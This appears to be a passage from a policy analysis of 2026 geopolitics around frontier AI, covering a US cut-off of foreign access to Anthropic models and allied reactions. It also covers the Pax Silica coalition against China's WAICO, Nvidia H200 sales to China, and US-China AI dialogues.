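The allies lost less than some accounts suggest. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access days after Anthropic offered it, but ENISA had never been able to use the model. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that no European bank had it either. Anthropic also said the order did not affect its other models, so foreign organisations already using Mythos Preview could presumably continue. Most foreign users, like Americans, lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

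The more serious loss was time, because defenders are racing attackers to find the same flaws. American organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, but on July 1 Anthropic was still arranging access for its foreign partners. Allies do benefit from some of the American work, since software companies normally send repairs to customers everywhere. However, they need to use a model themselves to examine software written in Europe or how their own networks are set up.

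The order also applied to foreign safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards and could have given a second opinion on the Amazon jailbreak, but the order barred its British staff as foreign nationals. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a cross-border crisis such as a financial crash.

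### Reactions in Brussels, Paris, London and Ottawa

The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). On June 15, Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was not a security risk, a complaint she had also made about the AI Diffusion Rule (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The liberal group in the European Parliament strongly condemned the decision and called for faster investment in European AI (Aziz-Rohlje, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, 2026).

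The Commission still kept negotiating, and by July 1 it had a delegation in the United States planning regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

France argued for both access and independence. President Emmanuel Macron pressed for access as host of the G7 summit, which opened in Evian three days after the order. On June 17 he predicted progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed ways to increase European autonomy. Elsewhere in Europe, some experts wanted huge joint investment, while others thought Europe could not catch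 up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that national security policy is moving decisions about access to AI models out of open politics. It notes that the executive order of June 2 uses a classified threshold to determine which models American officials see first.

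The clearest Canadian responses came from business. The customer that sued the American government had employees in Canada who used Fable 5. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Toronto AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stands to gain if he is right.

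### The "trusted partners" scheme

At the summit's opening dinner, delegates talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. One of Reuters' diplomatic sources said delegates discussed it with the Americans, while Granados Hernández writes in *US AI export controls cause furor* that Lutnick pitched it.

Another of Reuters' sources said the partners could have been countries or companies. If a country qualified, its government could decide which hospitals and banks most needed the model, whereas the US government would make that decision if only companies qualified.

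European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in both Europe's and America's interest. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), she said that Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected. An unfixed flaw in a Frankfurt bank can hurt a bank in New York.

The G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also agreed to share data and develop common methods for assessing models, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. They announced no scheme, and neither step gave any ally access to a model.

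Lutnick's letter of June 26 again used the phrase "trusted partners", but the organisations on his list were all American. He lifted the ban four days later, so allies no longer needed an exemption. In mid-July Bitter still described the scheme only as a "reported initiative". It seems to have faded before anyone decided who would belong to it.

Granados Hernández warns that under such a scheme access becomes a privilege that Washington can withdraw, and allies compete for a place on the list. Washington might like that arrangement because, in Snyder's account of alliances, a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. The allies would prefer firm rules they had helped write. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

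### Access since July

The public can use Fable in the countries where Anthropic sells it, but access to new and less restricted models depends on the user.

| User | Latest reported access |
|---|---|
| American government | Early access to important new models before release, under Anthropic's commitments of June 30 |
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 since late June |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Anthropic was arranging Mythos 5 access with the government in July |
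| ENISA | An offer of Mythos, but no working access on July 1 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models before release, after a break in September and October |

On July 1 the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA has received Mythos since. In the meantime, the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

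By August the White House had drawn up a framework for examining models before release but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Allied governments would therefore have trouble knowing what checks a model must pass before their own experts can see it.

Britain faced this problem in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's work on Mythos 5.1, the company's next model, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026).

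The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*. Britain got its early access back in about two weeks. But a White House request had been enough to end that access in September, so the legal doubts about Lutnick's June order give allies only limited reassurance.

### The comparison with Snowden

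Kerry was acting commerce secretary in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' communications from American internet companies. President Barack Obama assured Americans that it did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks that the order of June 2026 likewise "brands allies as adversaries" and will push them towards other suppliers.

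Both PRISM and the June 2026 order drew a line between Americans and all foreigners, and both put the burden of a security decision on private companies. But PRISM made foreigners fear spying, whereas the order made them fear being cut off. In Farrell and Newman's terms, PRISM was a panopticon effect and the order was a chokepoint effect. A European company worried about spying could keep its American supplier and encrypt its data or go to court, but neither step helps if the supplier has to switch the service off. The only real protection is another supplier, which costs much more, so the fear of cut-offs could eventually change European policy more than the fear of spying did. However, the order lasted 18 days, whereas PRISM had run for years and continued after the leak.

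The concrete consequences of Snowden's disclosures came slowly. Germany's government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. But American companies still hold most of the European cloud market. The lasting damage was mainly legal and political. Kerry gives no estimate of lost sales for either episode.

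He published his commentary on July 1, 2026, too early to measure the damage from the order. The definite losses by then were the interruption and the delay to ENISA's access. Much of the order's other effect was alarm. Virkkunen called it "another wake-up call", and some European lawmakers called it a kill switch, but neither Kerry nor Chatham House names a customer that moved a contract because of it.

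Figures on sovereign AI spending do not measure the order's effect. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries, but governments could hardly have started most of them in the three weeks after the order. Bitter's examples of growing independence include the EU's InvestAI programme, which dates from February 2025, more than a year before the order.

In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still offline, the EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica. This is the best early evidence of how governments responded, and it suggests that they still saw more to gain from working with Washington for the time being, even though the order had given them a new reason to want alternatives.

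## Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition of governments that would cooperate on AI supply chains. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, including several that had objected to American limits on chips and models. By then China had founded a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 countries. Kazakhstan joined both, and American officials drafted a letter telling their partners to choose between the two.

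### What signatories promise

The original declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is about a page long. It covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to frontier models. Signatories agree to cooperate on investment security and on unfair trade practices such as dumping. They "understand the importance of coordinating" how they enforce their technology controls against "countries or entities of concern", and "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks". In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

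The declaration's wording commits its members to little. It sets no export limits, payments or deadlines, creates no staff or court, and has no procedure for leaving or for expelling a member. The European Commission consulted the State Department before the EU joined and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

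A later version, which the Lithuanian government published as the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is milder still.

| Subject | December 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" ones | "Excessive" ones |
| Enforcing technology controls | Coordination against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperation, with no mention of such countries |
| Information networks | "Only trusted" networks, free from the control of countries of concern | "Trusted" networks |
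| President Trump | Recalls his call for a new era of economic diplomacy | No mention of him |

A government whose phone networks contain Chinese equipment could sign the later version more comfortably. Neither version bars signatories from joining a Chinese organisation.

The loose wording also made the declaration easy to approve. De Leeuw and Rezvani point out in *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in* that the Dutch parliament did not have to consent because the text is not a treaty. In Putnam's terms, the Dutch government avoided a ratification fight, but Washington also learned little about which restrictions parliament would accept later.

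### From seven signatories to 25

Accounts differ on which countries signed at Pax Silica's launch on December 12, 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven. NE Global includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but the Netherlands did not sign until June 2026, so ITIF's lower figure is probably right.

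| By | Signatories | Newcomers included |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | The founders |
| May 2026 | 15 | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Norway |
| August 2026 | 25 | The EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan |

Pax Silica grew mostly by deliberately recruiting countries with something to supply. The Atlantic Council credits Japan and South Korea with chipmaking skill, Australia with minerals, and Sweden with 5G equipment. When Norway became the 15th signatory, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, pointed to the country's sovereign wealth fund and mineral reserves, GovConExec reported.

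India did not take part in the launch, and some Indians worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. It signed in February 2026, at the end of an AI summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, contrasts the declaration with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India in the middle group for chip access. The declaration promised trusted partners the full range of AI technology and, at the time, attached no licensing requirement. India needs that access because it depends on Nvidia and Google chips for computing power. Bhandari still expects it to hedge against relying too heavily on the United States. If India shuts Chinese suppliers out of its AI industry, he expects it to act for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

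Qatar and the United Arab Emirates brought energy and state investment funds. The Emirates had already negotiated its chip imports directly with Trump in 2025, so it did not need Pax Silica to get chips. It may have valued the status of membership, since the Atlantic Council notes that the Emirates, India and Singapore had resented their place in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Signatories also get what the State Department calls "concierge" help buying American AI products. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration, Advancing U.S.–U.A.E. Partnership on AI* stresses private investment in AI, manufacturing and minerals.

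The EU signed Pax Silica for several reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites more resilient chip supplies, better coordination with allies and new business for European companies. It also says that signing contributes to European technological sovereignty, although the United States leads the coalition. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, and the Commission wanted member states to join as a bloc, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Newswav reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington.

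France, the main sceptic, had described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe. It and several other governments asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to control exports and screen investments. The Commission partly answered that question by assuring them that the declaration was not binding. According to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), the European Parliament did not debate the decision beforehand, and the Commission published no impact assessment.

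Verfassungsblog also dates the member states' approval to early June, before the United States banned foreign access to Anthropic's models. Because European governments had already decided to join, the EU's signature later that month is weaker evidence of its reaction to the ban than the timing suggests, though the ban did not change their minds. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, signed on June 23, the same week his government was lobbying against the MATCH Act.

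### The AI Opportunity Statement

At a Pax Silica summit in Washington on June 25, 35 countries signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. ITIF adds that the statement concerns wider access to AI and the digital infrastructure behind it. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, so the 35 signatories are not the coalition's membership, although some news reports confuse the two.

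### What members have received

Pax Silica had produced few visible results by late 2026. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also hoped to attract private and state investors. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala as possible sources of money.

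The most concrete project would help customs officers check cargo, starting in Panama. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Officers could then inspect the riskiest shipments and speed others through. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips and minerals, something the United States cannot easily do by itself in foreign ports. The department offered up to $50 million and closed applications on August 20. In mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or begun work.

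Another disappointment for foreign companies is that they appear, according to the Atlantic Council, to be ineligible to join the groups that offer packages under the American AI Exports Program. Pax Silica members can therefore get help more easily as customers than as suppliers.

### China's organisation and its offer

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted the new group of 29 countries at an AI conference in Shanghai and promised it would help align global rules and technical standards. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes his warning that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country". Xi also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, an evident criticism of American export controls.

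Caixin Global describes WAICO as a permanent body meant to represent the Global South, broadly the world's developing countries. Pax Silica's declaration, by contrast, created no organisation. A permanent body can keep working on standards after a leaders' meeting ends, but that does not oblige members to follow them. Neither Caixin Global nor Capelouto describes duties that members accepted or a penalty for leaving. Capelouto also cites the analyst Kyle Chan, who thinks China's AI diplomacy has symbolic importance but little substance.

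China's main offer to poorer countries is cheap access to AI. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them, and Chinese officials promise training in how to use them. Capelouto calls this "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that language models process. He compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China financed ports, railways and telecom networks abroad.

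The offer appeals to governments that fear an American "kill switch". A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides later, though the ministry still needs chips and depends on Chinese developers for better versions. Capelouto reports that the June ban on Anthropic's models strengthened other countries' wish for technological independence, which helped China make its case at a UN conference in Geneva in July.

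Many of the officials he met were nonetheless wary of Chinese models, because developers have not disclosed the training data and the models can repeat Beijing's views on subjects such as Taiwan. Some governments are mixing suppliers. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's information technology commission, is developing a national model that startups can combine with American or Chinese ones, even though Chinese companies built the country's fibre network. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. The American government warns that accepting Chinese offers of partnership leads to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards.

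### Kazakhstan and the letter

Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 as the first member from Central Asia, and then joined WAICO. It was the only country known to belong to both, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report of August 14. Dual membership is a hedge that lets Kazakhstan seek American investment in its mines without offending a powerful neighbour, and it gives each side a reason to offer Kazakhstan more.

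Reuters reported that Kazakhstan's double membership had alarmed Washington. China had already restricted mineral exports during its tariff dispute with the United States. Pax Silica is supposed to provide alternatives to Chinese supplies, and a mineral producer with close ties to Beijing is a less dependable alternative.

The State Department addressed its draft letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including those that had never joined Pax Silica. The department wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It described the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and, without naming China, said governments could not combine it with the rival framework.

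This was a considerable change from the launch, when the State Department said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. As late as May 2026, the Trump administration assured Singapore that membership did not require it to choose between the United States and China, according to Caixin Global.

Washington may not have sent the letter. The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change, and the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Caixin Global's commentary says that by August Singapore had received a letter telling it to choose. This is the best evidence that the letter was delivered, but it is weak because the commentary quotes the same line that Reuters had published and may rest on the same leak.

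No government is known to have publicly answered the letter, if it was sent, and there is no sign that Kazakhstan left either group. De Leeuw and Rezvani still counted 25 participants in Pax Silica in December, the same number that ITIF gave for August.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten countries signed a more ambitious text at a Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories were the seven founders and three countries that had joined in the first months. None of the countries that joined in June signed, but this does not show that they refused, because Helberg had billed the meeting as a retreat for founders.

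The San Francisco Declaration defines what members want to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how, along with the parts and processes needed to make them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms. Signatories agreed to treat the safety of these supply chains as a "shared endeavour", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They proposed five working groups:

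1. policies that encourage innovation
2. the use of AI in important industries
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. secure industrial hubs
5. the security and resilience of technology

The declaration created no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any such measures depend on later decisions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten governments also did not agree on a common list of technologies to control, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times* and Euronews. Such a list would matter more than the definitions, because a Korean or Japanese licensing officer could use it to determine which exports to stop.

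Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments considered the definitions vague and feared for the EU's freedom to regulate. If almost any technology counts as "sensitive", Washington has more room to ask for new restrictions in the coalition's name.

The two sides even disagreed about the word "superintelligence", which the Trump administration wanted in the text. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood it to mean artificial intelligence, the term used in its AI Act. A footnote in the final version says that some participants use the word this way. Without a shared definition, these governments are still some way from agreeing to control superintelligence.

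On November 11, EU member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, too late for it to get permission to sign four days later. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign that same week. The Netherlands had still not signed shortly before a parliamentary debate set for December 10, when De Leeuw and Rezvani described their government as about to sign. Germany, Sweden and the Commission do not appear to have signed by early December either. Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on December 3, but its article was mainly about the original ceremony and may have missed a later signature.

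China's foreign ministry responded on November 16 that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that splitting supply chains would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of the Chinese market. It also cited an American think tank's finding that many middle powers were "joining everything". That finding is awkward for Beijing too, because those countries have not chosen China.

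### What binds members and what leaving would cost

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size by August 2026 | 25 signatories | 35 signatories | 29 countries |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement | Permanent organisation |
| Main attraction | Help with buying American AI, joint investment | Closer ties with Washington | Open models, training, a voice in standards |
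| Known penalty for leaving | None | None | None |

Pax Silica has no formal penalty for leaving, but a departing member could still suffer in its access to chip licences, trade deals or military protection, which Washington decides separately. A treaty ally such as Japan has more to lose than Kazakhstan, so the declaration binds its signatories to very different degrees.

Membership has so far given countries little protection from American rules. The November rule on chip licences took effect for Singapore four days after the country signed the San Francisco Declaration. The MATCH Act still threatens toolmakers in the Netherlands and in Japan, a founder member. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Ding Chun, a professor at Fudan University, who warned that members might face American extraterritorial rules.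 That is possible, but the Dutch would have faced the MATCH Act even if they had not joined.

Anyone can download China's open models, so a government can get most of what Beijing offers without joining WAICO. Membership may still bring training or influence over technical standards, but Beijing cannot punish a country for leaving by cutting off access to models it has already published.

### Whether a coalition should demand exclusive membership

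The case for exclusivity is that a member with ties to the rival is less valuable to its partners. They may hesitate to share sensitive chip technology or intelligence on smuggling with it, and they cannot rely on its minerals in a crisis. Drezner prefers small, durable sanctions coalitions, which supports a version of this argument. A strict rule also shows which countries are committed before a crisis occurs.

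The case against exclusive membership is that some members will leave. Suppose that 25 members each contribute one unit while they are free to join a rival, and that exclusive members trust each other enough to contribute 25 percent more. Exclusivity then raises total contributions only if more than 20 members stay.

| Members who leave | Members who stay | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 × 1.25 = 31.25 |
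| 2 | 23 | 23 × 1.25 = 28.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 × 1.25 = 25 |
| 8 | 17 | 17 × 1.25 = 21.25 |

The coalition's value rises if it loses fewer than five members and falls if it loses more than five. In general, if trust raises each remaining member's contribution by a share *g*, the coalition can lose up to *g* / (1 + *g*) of its members without falling in value.

Exclusivity looks worse for Pax Silica than in this example, for two reasons. Only one member was known to have joined WAICO, so a ban would change little about how the other 24 behave and would probably add little trust. Members also differ greatly in importance. Losing the Netherlands, and ASML with it, would hurt far more than losing a country that signed mainly to show goodwill. Losing even Kazakhstan would hurt, because the Atlantic Council thinks that Australia and India cannot meet the coalition's mineral needs by themselves.

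The demand is also hard to enforce for AI software. Caixin Global argues that Singapore could not keep Chinese models out even if it wanted to, because developers can download them, and that trying would damage its economy. Chips are easier to control because officials can count them and stop shipments. Singapore's membership in WAICO does not by itself determine whether its companies use Chinese models or whether American chips reach China.

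Washington could instead demand exclusivity in particular dealings, as in G42's agreement with Microsoft. That agreement's condition on Chinese equipment addressed a specific risk, inspectors could check it, and G42 received something valuable in return. A government can accept such a condition without publicly choosing a side, so it is easier to defend at home than the general demand for loyalty in the letter.

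Events since August do not settle the argument. Pax Silica gained ten signatories in one week in June and apparently none between August and early December, as one would expect if the leaked letter had frightened candidates away. But most of the obvious candidates had already joined, and a summit concentrates signatures in a single week. Singapore's signing of the San Francisco Declaration, three months after the demand to choose became public, is some evidence on the other side. As far as is known, Singapore did not give up Chinese models when it signed, so it may have judged that Washington would not enforce the demand.

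## American dealings with China and the allies left outside

In August 2026 American officials were drafting the letter that told partners to choose between the United States and China. By then President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful AI chip and to open talks with Beijing on AI, and he was about to host Xi Jinping in Washington. Until then, allies had mostly complained that American rules were too strict. A leading country can also strain a coalition by easing its own restrictions while its partners keep theirs, or by negotiating with the rival without them.

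### The decision to sell H200 chips

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. He said he had informed Xi but mentioned no allied government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Until then, the best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy was the H20, which Trump had allowed that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The H200's processing performance rating is nearly seven times the H20's and about a third higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

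The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The department had normally refused licences for chips this powerful, but would now judge each application separately. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and the buyer had to show that it would not use them for military purposes. Shipments to China of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government set out to collect its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing.

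China bought fewer chips than the rule allowed. Its officials at first discouraged purchases, then reportedly let a few large companies place orders. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. He also said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

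### What the sale meant for allied companies

Defenders of the sale could argue that it is consistent with the controls on chip-making equipment, because American chips would take customers from Huawei while the controls would keep Huawei from making enough chips of its own. But this combination spreads the costs and benefits unevenly.

| Companies | What American policy stops them selling to China | What they gain from H200 sales |
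|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Their best machines for advanced fabs | Nothing directly |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States) | Machines and servicing for advanced fabs | Nothing directly |
| SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Possible orders for the memory inside the chip |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Advanced AI processors for Chinese designers | Manufacturing orders |
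| Nvidia (United States) | Blackwell and newer chips | The sales, less the government's 25 percent |

American toolmakers lose too, so Washington was not simply favouring its own companies over foreign ones. Taiwan and South Korea could even profit from the sale of H200s to China. But American rules have restricted sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, even though Nvidia can now ship the same kind of memory there inside an H200. In the month that Trump approved the sale, the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix only one year's permission to bring equipment to their own Chinese factories.

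The Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have the clearest grievance. Lord Cockfield made a similar complaint in 1982, when Americans kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while their allies bore most of the cost of the pipeline sanctions. This time the American government would also collect a share of the revenue, while the Dutch and Japanese governments receive nothing for the sales their companies gave up.

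There is no sign that either government relaxed its equipment controls in response. Both have security reasons for keeping them, and the United States could still apply its own law to their companies. Any damage is more likely to appear when Washington asks for something new. Even then, it is hard to establish in the dispute over servicing Chinese machines, because negotiations had achieved little for years before the sale.

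American officials also disagreed with each other. In November Bessent played down his stated disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Allied governments trying to predict American policy therefore had evidence for both a harder and a softer line in the same week.

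### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, but Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They date the push to resume talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

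Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue between their governments when they met in Beijing in May. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the two countries the "two leading AI powers" in a statement on the government website gov.cn. Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups.

| Meeting in 2026 | What came out of it | What remained unclear |
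|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | Its agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A named dialogue, due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | According to Bessent, agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would apply it |

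The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would count as an incident. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

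On November 10 Bessent described a wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods would not limit what companies may build.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese account, a Xinhua report carried in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", but the report describes no agreement about military decisions. Nine days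 after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The two governments also used different words for the technology. According to the White House, they had agreed in September to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but in Xinhua's report on Shenzhen, only Trump uses that term and Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence. Washington had announced the agreement weeks before the European Commission asked for a note explaining the same term in the San Francisco Declaration.

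### What allies heard and how they responded

On the day he met Xi, Trump also held the first three-way summit of American, Chinese and Russian leaders, with Xi and Vladimir Putin. They discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). The summit makes allied reactions harder to interpret, because governments unsettled by that week's diplomacy had reasons to worry besides AI.

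Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke with Trump at a regional summit shortly before his talks in Shenzhen. Afterwards he called her from his plane and briefed her for 20 minutes on his meetings with Xi and Putin, according to Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin*. He also reaffirmed his commitment to the alliance. She told reporters that the two countries were "now more trusted allies than ever", but acknowledged one disagreement, over the International Criminal Court. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court and its Japanese president, and the three leaders had just warned the court not to abuse its jurisdiction.

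Japanese officials were less confident in private. They worried that the United States, Russia and China might meet regularly, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026). One said, "We were relieved that nothing major was decided at the summit." Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara promised to communicate closely with allies and maintain "a free and open international order".

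South Korea's main concern was North Korea. Before the summit, President Lee Jae Myung's office said discussions directly affecting the country should sufficiently reflect its views and interests (The Korea Times, *Lee arrives in Shenzhen for APEC summit*, 2026). Trump later confirmed that the three leaders had discussed dangers on the Korean Peninsula. Lee had already met Xi separately and asked him to play a constructive role there (Yi, *Lee asks Xi's 'constructive role' over Korean Peninsula issues*, 2026). Xi backed talks between Washington and Pyongyang as one way to calm the situation. He and Lee also finished negotiating the services and investment parts of their countries' free trade agreement.

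Taiwan had the most at stake but the least chance of a seat at the talks, since Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and refuses to treat its government as an equal. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Earlier presidents said the same, but Beijing has long wanted Washington to say that it opposes independence. Still, Xi raised AI safety and Taiwan in the same meeting, and Taipei could not tell whether he would one day ask for a concession on one in return for progress on the other.

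European governments were further from these talks. Their clearest official response to the new vocabulary was the Commission's request for an explanatory note, and their larger disputes with Washington that autumn were about ASML and access to American models. At APEC, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position gave European governments little hope of shaping a wider agreement.

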